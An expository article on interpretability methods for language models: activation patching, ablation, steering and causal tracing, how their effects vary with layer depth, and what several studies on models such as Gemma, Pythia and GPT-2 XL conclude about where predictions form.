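# How the effects of activation patching and ablation change with depth in language models, and what they show about where predictions form

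## How a language model predicts a token and how researchers intervene on it

A large language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Almost all current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The smallest version of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) has twelve layers, and Llama 3.1 70B (Meta, 2024) has eighty. Each layer adjusts the numbers it receives from the layer below. Training sets the weights that determine these adjustments, so no one can tell from the code what each layer does.

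Activation patching and ablation are experiments that test how a model's internal state affects its prediction. A researcher changes the state at one layer, runs the rest of the computation, and measures how much the prediction changes. Repeating this at every layer gives a depth profile, which is a curve of effect against depth. Researchers have used these profiles as evidence of where in the model a prediction forms, though the profiles depend a good deal on exactly what the researcher changed and measured.

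### One prompt through the layers

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" as a running example, a prompt that a competent model continues with "Rome". For simplicity, we treat each word as one token, so the prompt has four positions. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. At this point, the vector at "Colosseum" identifies that word, and the vector at "in" contains no information about Italy.

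Each layer then makes two additions. Attention moves information between positions: for each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works within each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer $l$ of the usual design as

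$$a_l = \mathrm{SelfAttention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$
$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream at all positions on entry to layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP. Norm rescales each position's vector to a standard size. Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so $h_{l+1}$ is the embedding plus everything that layers up to and including $l$ have added. A layer can still cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.

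After the last layer, $L$, the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix with one column for each token in its vocabulary:

$$y = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W^{out})$$

The product gives every token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Only the scores at the prompt's last position determine the next token. In the example, that is the position of "in".

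These models are decoder-only transformers, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position therefore has access to the whole prompt. The model reads "Colosseum" at the second position and predicts "Rome" at the fourth, and only attention can carry information between the two. The equations don't determine when attention does this or what information it moves. The model might work out "Rome" at the position of "Colosseum" and then move the answer to "in", or it might move the landmark's identity to "in" and look up the city there.

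### Copying a state from one run into another

An activation is any intermediate value in this computation. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model, the receiver run, with the matching activation from another, the donor run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides the procedure into three passes. First, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt ("The Colosseum is in") and stores its activations. Second, the researcher runs it on a corrupted prompt ("The Louvre is in"), for which it predicts "Paris". Third, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt again but overwrites the activation at one chosen layer and position with the stored one, and the model computes everything after that point from the new value. If the model now predicts "Rome", the patched activation contained enough of the information that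 distinguishes the Colosseum from the Louvre to change the prediction.

Patching to restore a damaged run is also called denoising. In noising, the researcher copies activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and looks for those whose replacement stops the model from predicting "Rome". Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour.

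Damaging a component and restoring it can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer) copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and in the next layer a neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Replacing the head, the neuron or either word's embedding with its value from a prompt of random words breaks the completion, so all of them are necessary. When the model instead runs on the random words, restoring only the head's clean value does nothing, because the other half of the neuron's input is still wrong. Restoring only the neuron's clean value brings "Prize" back, because that value already contains the result of all the clean computation below it. A successful patch at a late layer therefore shows that the information had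 arrived by that layer, but not where it originated.

The opposite pattern appears when either of two heads can do the same job alone. Restoring either one recovers the prediction, but damaging only one changes nothing because the other still works. A researcher who only damaged single heads would therefore miss both.

Patching results also depend on the choice of prompts, since a patch can only reveal components that respond differently to the two prompts. Swapping "Colosseum" for "Louvre" lets researchers trace information about the landmark. Swapping "is in the city of" for "is in the country of" lets them trace which attribute the model retrieves, and using an Italian version of the sentence lets them trace where the model represents the language of the text. The Colosseum–Louvre comparison would miss a component that promotes place names in general, even though that component matters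 for the answer.

Researchers can patch the whole residual stream at one layer and position, or a smaller part of the computation, such as the output of one MLP or attention head. Path patching is narrower still because it changes only what one component sends to another.

These experiments grew out of causal mediation analysis, which splits a cause's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that bypasses it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; originally 2001) defined the split so that it also holds in nonlinear systems. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to language models by treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. To measure an indirect effect, they keep the prompt "The nurse said that" but set one component to the value it would take if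 "man" replaced "nurse", which is equivalent to patching that component from a donor run.

### Removing, skipping and adding

Ablation removes a component's contribution without needing a matched pair of prompts. If $A(x)$ is the component's output on input $x$, zero ablation replaces it with 0, mean ablation replaces it with the average of $A$ over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with $A(x')$ for some unrelated input $x'$. All three measure how much worse the model does without the component's information about the particular input, so they are tests of necessity. Resample ablation resembles a damaging patch, except that its donor prompt is random instead of carefully matched.

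The replacement value can itself cause problems. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for an activation and find the mean slightly more principled. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that an ablation combines. Deletion is the loss of information that later layers needed. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which may cause later layers to process the input as if it were a different one, or give them a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

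To estimate how much of an ablation's damage comes from spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. Like the usual replacements, this constant holds no information about the input, so any extra damage from the usual methods must come from spoofing. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, the least harmful constant for the median component caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Spoofing therefore accounted for most of the median component's loss under each of the usual methods on that task. It is one reason why patching and ablation can give different results for the same component.

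Layer skipping passes the residual stream around a layer, so that the layer adds nothing. Csordás and colleagues set $h_{s+1} := h_s$ for the skipped layer $s$ and let the later layers run on the result. This is equivalent to zero-ablating the layer's attention and MLP outputs together, and it measures how much the later computation and the final prediction depend on what the layer adds. A patch of the residual stream instead replaces the accumulated sum of all layers so far, so a layer may matter little when skipped even if a patch at the same depth flips the answer.

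Steering adds a vector to the stream and leaves the rest of the state in place. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which looks for signs that models plan rhymes ahead, uses a common method to build its steering vectors. It averages the activations over prompts in one rhyme scheme and over prompts in another, then takes the difference $v$. The experimenter adds $\alpha v$ at a chosen layer and position, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and counts how often the model switches to the other rhyme. This tests whether changing the state along a single direction is sufficient to change the rhyme. A failure is hard to interpret because the direction may be wrong or $\alpha$ may be too small.

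### Putting a number on the effect

Most patching studies need a measure finer than "the answer changed". The usual one is the logit difference, the score of one candidate token minus the score of another, which in the example is logit("Rome") minus logit("Paris"). Zhang and Nanda normalise the change by the full gap between the two unpatched runs. In terms of donor and receiver the normalised effect is

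$$E = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{receiver}}{LD_{donor} - LD_{receiver}}$$

In an example with invented numbers, the logit difference is 4 in the Colosseum run and −3 in the Louvre run, where the model prefers "Paris". A researcher copies the layer-10 state at "Colosseum" into the Louvre run, and the difference rises to 2.6. The effect is (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 5.6 / 7 = 0.8. An effect of 0 would mean that the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 would mean that it moved the output to the donor's value. The effect can also fall below 0 or exceed 1. For example, a patched difference of 5 would give an effect of 1.14.

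The logit difference is a better measure than the probability of "Rome" because each component adds to the residual stream, and these additions translate roughly into additions to the logits, whereas probabilities respond exponentially. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. However, a patch that merely breaks the model also lowers the wrong answer's logit, which can look like progress towards the right answer in the logit difference, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

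### Reading a depth profile

Suppose a researcher patches the residual stream at every layer, once at "Colosseum" and once at "in", and plots the normalised effect against depth. The architecture fixes the ends of both curves. At the embedding, patching "Colosseum" into the Louvre prompt is the same as changing the word, so the effect is exactly 1. Patching "in" there replaces a vector with an identical one, so the effect is 0. After the last layer the values are reversed, because the output depends only on the last position. The experiment shows at which layers between these ends the first curve falls and the second rises, and how abruptly. That range of layers is the handoff, in which information relevant to the answer moves from an earlier token to the last position.

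*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports this shift, from the subject of the sentence to the final token, in the open model OLMo-2-13B, which had to complete sentences such as "the student will be seen by the" with the right noun. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) shows a more detailed sequence in Llama-3.1-8B on weekday questions, where the model adds a number of days (the offset) to an input day. The offset reaches the last position at layer 15. Patching the input day at its own token stops affecting the answer after layers 15 to 17, and the answer appears at the last position from about layer 18. This suggests that the offset and the input day reach the last position separately and that the model adds them there.

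Not all models show this kind of handoff. In the rhyme experiments of *Where's the Plan?*, steering Gemma-3-27B at the last word of a line works in the early layers and loses its effect around layer 30, where steering at the following line break begins to work. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering at the last word works at every layer tested, and steering at the line break never has an effect distinguishable from noise.

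Some features of a profile are artefacts of the set-up. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) notes that patching the residual stream at all positions at once is uninformative, because the later layers then receive the donor's complete state and the effect is 1 at every depth. Architecture can also flatten part of a curve. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that the last 18 of 42 layers in Gemma-4-E4B-it reuse attention inputs from earlier layers, so nothing reads the states at earlier positions from layer 23 onward. Patching those states has no effect, whatever they contain, and a researcher who did not know this could mistake the drop for a handoff of information to later positions.

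The choice of measure can also change which layer appears decisive. Heimersheim and Nanda plot one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium under several measures, using a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower is located. The rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15, but its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly.

Comparing models of different sizes requires relative depth, which is a layer's index divided by the number of layers. Layer 18 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B is at 0.56. Some papers divide by the number of layers minus one so that the last layer is at 1, which puts layer 18 at 0.58. This discrepancy is small compared with the others.

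### Three meanings of "where the prediction forms"

People who say that a prediction forms at some layer may mean that information about the answer first appears there at any position, that this information reaches the last position there, or that the output stops changing there. These three events can happen at layers that are far apart in the same model.

*MicroLens* (2026) distinguishes the layer where information first appears in a model from the layer where it reaches the last position. The paper studies Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers, using prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin", the model must first identify the state as Texas. In a readout that the paper calls the J-lens, the state's name is among the top five words at the city token from about layer 7 (relative depth 0.21). Replacing Texas with California there makes the model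 answer "Sacramento", which shows that the model uses this information. The state's name reaches the last position only by layer 25 (relative depth 0.74).

The earlier figure depends on the readout method. The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to get a provisional prediction, finds the state at the city token only from layer 22. A readout therefore gives the latest layer by which the information must exist, and a better readout may find it at an earlier layer. The figure also depends on the question. For cities outside the United States, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of items, which looks more like a memorised link from city to capital than like two steps, from city to country and then to capital.

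Readouts can also overstate what a model uses. In *When and How Long?*, their paper on calendar dates, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) warn that a linear probe (a simple classifier or regression trained on activations) can decode a quantity almost perfectly even when the model doesn't use it. Researchers therefore also need an intervention to show that information found at a layer contributes to the prediction.

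Residual-stream patching is best at measuring when the information that determines the answer reaches the last position. A patch at that position can succeed even if applying the output step at the same layer would yield some other word, because the state already contains information that later layers will turn into "Rome".

Researchers find where the output stops changing by comparing the provisional prediction at the last position after each layer with the final prediction. The top token may stop changing while its probability keeps rising for many layers, so a study that tracks only the top token will place the end of the process at an earlier layer than one that tracks the whole distribution.

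## Swapping a token's whole state between two prompts

The simplest patching experiment copies the entire residual stream at one token, after one layer, from a donor prompt into a receiver prompt. *MicroLens* runs it on a recall task in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it. The receiver prompt gives five worked examples that pair a country with its capital, then ends with "Q: Russia" and, on the next line, "A:". The model answers "Moscow". The donor prompt is identical except that "Japan" replaces "Russia", and the two prompts line up token for token. The experiment copies the "Japan" state over the "Russia" state at each layer in turn.

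Copying the state for Japan into the country's position changes the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo" at every layer up to 21. From layer 22 onward, the model still answers "Moscow" despite the copy, because the information needed to produce the capital has already moved from that position to later tokens. In a test on 20 pairs of countries, from about the same depth onward, copying the states of the tokens that follow the country works better than copying the country's own state.

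On the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the switch from the city token to the last token comes three layers later. The donor prompt names Oakland, so a successful copy changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Up to layer 24, copying the city token's state works and copying the last token's state has no effect. From layer 25, the reverse is true. The last token, "is", directly follows the city's name, so the information can't pass through a token in between. In the Russia prompt it could, because a line break and the letter "A" separate the country from the final colon.

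### What the architecture fixes in advance

As in the Colosseum and Louvre example, the ends of these curves would look the same in any transformer. When the prompts differ at one earlier token, swapping that token's state has an effect of 1 before the first layer and 0 after the last, and swapping the last token's state gives the reverse.

So the results "Tokyo" at the bottom of Gemma and "Moscow" at the top were certain before anyone ran the experiment. The two curves also had to cross somewhere, as they would even in a network with random weights, as long as the two prompts produce different outputs.

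Only the part of the curves between the endpoints is evidence about Gemma. The curves cross near layer 22, but they could have crossed at layer 5 or layer 33. They could also have left a range of layers where neither patch works, which would suggest that the information was at a token between the two patched positions. A range where both patches work would suggest that the last position had received enough information to determine the answer but was still reading from the earlier token, so patching the earlier token could still override that information.

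If the prompts differ at several earlier tokens and the experimenter patches only one of them, the curve starts at the effect of changing that one token, which may be small, and still ends at 0. Tokens before the first difference have the same states in both runs, so patching them has no effect.

If the prompts differ only in their last token, patching the last position gives an effect of 1 at every layer. Earlier positions can't attend to the last token, so their states are the same in both runs, and the patch replaces the only state that differs. The experiment's design guarantees this result, so it isn't evidence about the model.

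### Replacing keys and values in every layer

Some experimenters patch many layers at once, and here too the architecture can determine the result. They usually patch keys and values. Attention compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and this comparison sets how much it reads of that earlier position's value vector.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that label sentences with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for complaints. The model has to label a new sentence the same way. The donor prompt exchanges the two labels throughout, which reverses the right answer. Gao and Gao measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats (natural-logarithm units). A difference of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as probable as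 the other.

When Gao and Gao copied the keys and values at the label tokens from the donor into every layer of the receiver, the margin changed exactly as much as it does when the labels are exchanged, by −7.18 nats in Qwen3-4B, −5.55 in SmolLM3-3B and −4.92 in Llama-3.2-3B. They point out that this only checks their code, since every transformer would give the same result.

The proof is by induction over layers. Let $D$ be the set of positions at which the two prompts differ, and suppose that the last position is not in $D$. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the patched run's state at position $i$ on entry to layer $\ell$, and $\tilde h_i^{\ell}$ for the donor's. In every layer, the experimenter replaces the keys and values at all positions in $D$ with the donor's. The claim is that

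$$h_i^{\ell} = \tilde h_i^{\ell} \quad \text{for every } i \notin D \text{ and every layer } \ell.$$

On entry to the first layer the claim holds, because the two prompts have the same tokens outside $D$ and therefore the same embeddings.

Now suppose that it holds on entry to layer $\ell$. For a position $i$ outside $D$, attention computes

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ depend only on the query $q_i$ and the keys $k_j$. (This is one head, and the same holds for each.) The query comes from $h_i^{\ell}$, which equals the donor's state. If $j$ is outside $D$, its key and value come from $h_j^{\ell}$, which also equals the donor's state. If $j$ is in $D$, the experimenter has put the donor's key and value there. Every term in the sum is therefore the donor's, and so is $a_i$. The MLP works within one position, so its output at $i$ is the donor's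 as well, and the claim holds on entry to the next layer.

After the last layer, the state at the last position is therefore the donor's state, and the output is the donor's output. The positions in $D$ keep their own residual streams, but they can affect other positions only through the keys and values that the experimenter has replaced. The argument holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network.

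Patching only some layers is informative because the model could have read the labels in other layers. In SmolLM3-3B, the label tokens' keys and values in layers 21 to 29 account for −2.94 nats of the −5.55-nat effect. In Qwen3-4B, the values alone in those layers account for 86% of the effect.

Gao and Gao also changed one example's sentence from one class to the other and left its label in place. The label token is neither the changed word nor the last position, so its state starts out identical in both runs, and no position attends to it after the last layer. Patching it therefore has no effect at either end, and any effect in between is evidence about the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, changing the sentence moves the margin by −0.23 nats. Patching the label tokens' keys and values moves it by −0.02 in layers 0 to 6, −0.15 in layers 7 to 13, −0.15 in layers 14 to 20, and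 −0.04 in layers 21 to 27. The early layers have not yet written the sentence's class into the label token, and by the late layers other positions have already attended to it. The four values add up to more than the whole effect, so they aren't shares of it.

### A state that carries the question but not yet the answer

Most of these experiments change one thing between the prompts, but *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) changes both the story and the question that follows it. One prompt, for example, tells a story about a veterinarian called Christopher in Valencia, then asks for the city of the story. The experiment replaces the state at the last position of one prompt, the receiver, with the state from another, the donor. The patched model can then give three meaningful answers: the receiver's original answer, the donor's answer, or the answer to the donor's question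 about the receiver's story.

In Pythia-2.8b, a 32-layer model from 2023, all three outcomes appear in turn. Swaps before layer 13 leave the receiver's answer unchanged. Swaps at layers 15 and 16 make the model answer the donor's question about the receiver's story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. After layer 27, the model gives the donor's answer with more than 80% of its usual probability. The architecture guarantees the first outcome at the earliest layers and the last outcome at the latest layers, but it doesn't guarantee the mixed answer in between. The state at layer 16 evidently contains the question in a form that later layers can apply to a different story.

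Accuracy on the mixed answer jumps from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15, on a scale where 0 is the result of answering a random question about the story. Variengien and Winsor doubt that the model works out what the question means in a single layer. They suggest that it does much of this work earlier, at the question's own tokens, and that attention moves the result to the last position at layer 15.

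The pattern is common in models of that generation. Variengien and Winsor built ORION, a collection of 15 such tasks covering question answering, translation, factual recall, variable binding, pattern copying and type hints in code. They tested 18 open models, from GPT-2 small with 125 million parameters to Llama 2 70B, and kept the 106 model-task pairs with accuracy above 70%. In 98 of them, a swap at the best layer gave the mixed answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives a correct answer. In Llama 2 70B, the best layer was between 39 and 43 of 80 on every task. In other models, the best layer came earlier for simple pattern copying, where the request takes little processing. Large models did not show the effect on an abstract version of that task.

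Two checks suggest that the swap works through the model's normal processing. The swap still worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the state contains more than the surface layout. Variengien and Winsor also compared the patched run with an ordinary prompt that joined the donor's question to the receiver's story, and found that the later components' attention patterns and direct effects on the output differed by less than 12%.

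They then used this effect to correct a model's wrong answers. They added text to a story that tricked Pythia-12b into naming the wrong city, which cut its accuracy to 15.5%. Replacing the last-position state with the one from a clean prompt, which asked the same kind of question about a different story, raised accuracy to 97.5%.

This design also shows that correct results for the same model, task and position can place the handoff at different layers, depending on the choice of prompts. If the donor and receiver had shared a story and differed only in the question, the mixed answer and the donor's answer would have been the same word, so the swap would have looked complete at layer 15. With the same question but different stories, a swap at layer 15 would have done nothing, and the handoff would have appeared somewhere between layers 16 and 27.

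### Handoffs in newer models

Models from 2024 onwards show the same movement towards the last position. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* reports a shift from the subject to the final token in OLMo-2-13B, on prompts where the model doesn't have to recall a fact because the answer is a noun in the prompt ("actor" in the receiver and "linguist" in the donor).

The paper also tests what a successful patch changes. It fits a formula that builds each layer's state from the sentence's words and their grammatical roles, then uses the formula to calculate the difference between having "linguist" and "actor" as the subject. Applying this calculated difference has almost the same effects as patching in a state from a second run, across all layers and 14 token positions (a correlation of 0.9998 and an average difference of 0.001). Close agreement is easier to get because most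 positions probably have effects near 0 at most layers, but the result fits the view that these patches replace one noun in the subject role and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) used a much longer task. Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, reads a hospital discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, reasons in text, and writes the codes that apply. The first letter of a code indicates its chapter, a broad clinical area. Saha Roy swapped in the residual stream from another patient's summary layer by layer and found that the position that produces this letter carried the chapter only from layer 24 onward.

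| Source | Model (layers) | What differs | Position patched | Result | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MicroLens* | Gemma-3-4B-it (34) | country | country token | stops working at layer 22 | 0.65 |
| *MicroLens* | Gemma-3-4B-it (34) | US city | last | starts working at layer 25 | 0.74 |
| Saha Roy | Qwen3-14B (40) | patient's summary | code token | chapter appears from layer 24 | 0.60 |
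| Variengien and Winsor | Pythia-2.8b (32) | story and question | last | donor's question from layer 15, donor's answer after layer 27 | 0.47 and 0.84 |
| Variengien and Winsor | Llama 2 70B (80) | passage and request | last | donor's request strongest at layers 39 to 43 | 0.49 to 0.54 |

An unreviewed preprint on Zenodo, *We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most* (2026), proposes a narrower range. According to its abstract, residual-stream swaps in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have almost no effect below a threshold at 62 to 71% of depth, and flip the output at or above it. The abstract calls this a transition to "causal commitment".

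Any swap at the last position goes from having no effect in early layers to having full effect in late ones, so that change is expected. Its location could be informative, but the abstract doesn't name the task or the token position, and the table shows how much the location depends on both. The proposed range also covers only about one of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. Whether such transitions are abrupt depends partly on the measure, and the experiments on multiple-choice answers test this more directly.

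### Swaps between two versions of a model

The donor state can also come from a different model, as long as the two are closely related. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave the same prompt to a base model and to a version its developers had fine-tuned on example dialogues, then swapped states between them. The models had to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. Laubrock scored them with $d'$, a measure of sensitivity that is 0 at chance and negative when a model rates human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. On 238 textbook summaries, fine-tuning lowered $d'$ from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 7B and from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus 1.5 8B.

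The architecture guarantees that swapping all positions between two prompts transfers the whole answer at every depth. Between two models, the same swap gives a hybrid of the donor's lower layers and the receiver's upper layers, so its behaviour must change from the receiver's to roughly the donor's as the swap moves up. Swapping only the states of the text being judged has an effect close to 0 at the first and last layers, because those states start out nearly the same in both models and nothing uses them after the last layer. An effect in the middle layers is therefore informative.

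Laubrock tested twelve layers between 2 and 32 in these 32-layer models. In OLMo 2, swapping the states of the text had no effect at any layer. Swapping the states after the text (the question and the cue for the answer) transferred the difference between the models from layer 12 on. With the fine-tuned model's states in those positions, the base model scored −0.50, the same as the fine-tuned model. In Apertus, swapping the text's states at layers up to 12 transferred between 22 and 64% of the difference, depending on the layer and the direction of the swap. From layer 14 on, swapping them had no effect, and swapping the states after the text transferred the difference.

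These scores are close to chance, where small disturbances can reorder the texts. Some hybrids also scored outside the range between the two models. For example, Apertus's base model scored −0.48 when it received the fine-tuned model's layer-12 states at the positions after the text, far below the fine-tuned model's −0.04. Laubrock can't release the German texts, but found a similar division on public data, where models judged whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Fine-tuning improved those answers in several models. By mid-depth, the improvement was in the states at the positions after the statement. In lower layers, the statement's own states contributed in all four models that Laubrock traced, strongly in one.

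Swapping the text's states at layer 16 can fail for the same reason as swapping "Russia" at layer 22. Laubrock notes that later positions have by then already taken in information from the receiver's own version of the text, so the failure doesn't show that the swapped states are irrelevant. The position of the difference also doesn't show which weights produce it. Placing the first eight fine-tuned layers of Apertus under 24 layers of the base model was enough to lower its score from 0.43 to −0.50.

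### A null result and a misaligned index

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) reports an experiment in which no layer stood out. Marín wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each with a correct and an incorrect one-token answer. The model processed each question twice, once with each answer appended. Marín then copied the residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect run, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the correct token's logit this restored.

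In LLaMA-2 13B, the average recovery was about 0 at every depth. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.32 (standard deviation 0.96) on questions that depend on a specialist rule and about 0 on the others. In StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery was complete at every layer, including the first, and averaged 1.38 on one group of questions.

Marín traces the StableLM result to a mismatch in layer numbering. The software stores that model's layers under a different name from the other two models' layers, and the index of the saved state no longer matched the layer where the code inserted it. The code therefore inserted a nearly finished state at every depth. Such a state already favours the donor's answer, and because each layer only adds to the stream, that preference can survive wherever the state is inserted. Marín excludes StableLM-2 and keeps the null result for the other two models, but does not decide whether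 the processing is spread over many layers or happens somewhere the patch missed.

The null result in LLaMA-2 13B is as much a warning sign as the full recovery in StableLM-2. As Marín describes the design, the two runs differ only in their last token, so a correct patch at that position must recover everything at every layer, as shown above. This includes the input to the first layer, from which Marín argues a valid patch cannot recover the answer.

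Marín may have found no effect because the runs differed in more than one token. The sample answers in the appendix are whole sentences, and if the model received those, a patch at one position would leave the other differences in place. The null result would then depend on how much of the answer Marín patched, and it still wouldn't show that the model's processing is spread across layers.

Errors like this are easy to catch because the forced results also test the code. Copying a run's own states back into it must change nothing at any layer, and a misaligned index fails this test. *We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most* lists this self-swap among its controls. Two other tests are checking the endpoints of the two curves and replacing the keys and values in every layer.

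### Why the handoff dates arrival and not computation

Swapping a token's whole state doesn't show whether the model works out "Moscow" at the "Russia" token and then moves it to the last position, or moves the country's identity there and then looks up the capital. In both cases, copying in the Japan state at the country token changes the answer until the transfer, because the copied state includes everything the model had computed at that token in the donor prompt. Copying the last position's state changes the answer from the transfer onward, because the later layers can do whatever computation remains.

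In the Dallas question, the model has already identified the US state at the city token by layer 21, at least four layers before the handoff at layer 25, and later tokens rely on it. Swapping the token's whole state can't reveal this, because it transfers the city along with everything derived from it. *MicroLens* makes a narrower edit, replacing Texas with California by exchanging only the component that stands for the US state. At layer 21, such edits produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, about as often as copying the whole token. Exchanging the component for the city's own name succeeded in only 65%.

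The second step, from the state to its capital, is harder to locate. The state's name is readable at the last token after the handoff, but swapping it there produces the new state's capital in at most 8% of pairs. In the Dallas example, the model answers "California" instead of "Sacramento". *MicroLens* concludes that the model computes the capital from the state's name at the city token, not from the copy at the last token. That may be right, but the edit uses word directions that, near the top of the network, increasingly resemble the ones that make the model output the word itself. The edit may therefore just push the model to say "California" without testing how it computes the capital.

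In Pythia-2.8b, information about the question reaches the last position at layer 15. Much of the computation happens after that, including retrieving the answer from the story. Experiments on calendar arithmetic similarly separate the question from the answer by steering each.

The relevant information can also be available before the token that a researcher patches. Saha Roy cut Qwen3-14B's reasoning short at earlier points and made it name a code immediately. For 36% of the 2,064 chapter choices, the model could already give the right chapter at some point after the previous code, typically seven tokens before it wrote the letter. The attention heads that mattered at that point were mostly in layers 12 to 23, while those that mattered most at the code token were mostly in layers 24 to 31.

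Saha Roy doesn't conclude that the model had made its choice by then. When he removed the 16 most important of the earlier heads but left the original reasoning in place, the preference for the letter fell only 23% as much as it did for the forced early answer. The text written in between could still supply the chapter.

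## Tracing recalled facts in GPT-2 XL

The swaps so far replaced one subject with another, such as "Russia" with "Japan". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues instead scrambled the subject with random noise, then restored the model's original internal states one at a time. They called this method causal tracing. From their experiments on GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, they concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts while the model processes the last token of the subject's name. Later researchers have repeated the experiment, changed its settings and disputed what it shows.

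### Scrambling the subject and restoring one state

A factual prompt names a subject and a relation, and the model has to supply the object. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly and ran each one through the three passes of activation patching.

In the clean run, the correct token has an average probability of 27.0%. In the corrupted run, the researchers add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens and no others. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and they draw ten noise samples for each prompt. The average probability of the correct token falls to 8.47%.

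In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researchers put back the clean state at one token $i$ and one layer $l$. The indirect effect of the restored state is

$$\mathrm{IE}(i,l) = P_{*,\ \mathrm{clean}\ h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

where $P_*[o]$ is the probability of the correct object $o$ in the corrupted run, and the other term is its probability after the restoration. Repeating this for every token and layer and averaging over the prompts gives a map of effects. The total effect, which is the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, is 18.6 percentage points. Dividing an indirect effect by the total gives a normalised effect, though in probabilities instead of logit differences.

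### An early site and a late site

Two regions of the map stand out. The late site is at the last position in the last layers, where a large effect is certain because the output depends on nothing else. The early site is at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers. It peaks at layer 15 (relative depth 0.31), where restoring one state recovers 8.7 points, or 47% of the total effect. (An appendix gives the restored probability there as 15.0%, which would make the effect 6.5 points, so the exact height of the peak is uncertain.)

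Meng and colleagues call the early site a new discovery, and the architecture does not guarantee that such a site exists. But one partial explanation for the rise towards layer 15 is that the noise covers the whole name, while the restoration repairs only one token. GPT-2 XL splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so restoring the embedding of "le" gives the model almost no information about which building the prompt refers to. By layer 15, the clean state at "le" also contains information that attention has moved from "Space" and "Need". If the subject were a single token, restoring its embedding would undo all the damage, and the curve would start at its maximum. Part of the rise may therefore reflect the model combining the tokens of a name, which it has to do before it can recall anything about what the name refers to.

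Sometimes an earlier token in a name matters more than the last one. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, restoring "Mitsubishi" has a large effect, while restoring "Electric" has little. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token is "Madame", which suggests that the model was guessing from a French title. In other prompts, no subject token has a strong effect.

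### The case for the MLPs

To find out which part of a layer produces the early site, Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the best window of MLP outputs, centred on layer 17, recovered 6.6 points, while the best window of attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last position, where a window centred on layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%, an effect of about 8 points.

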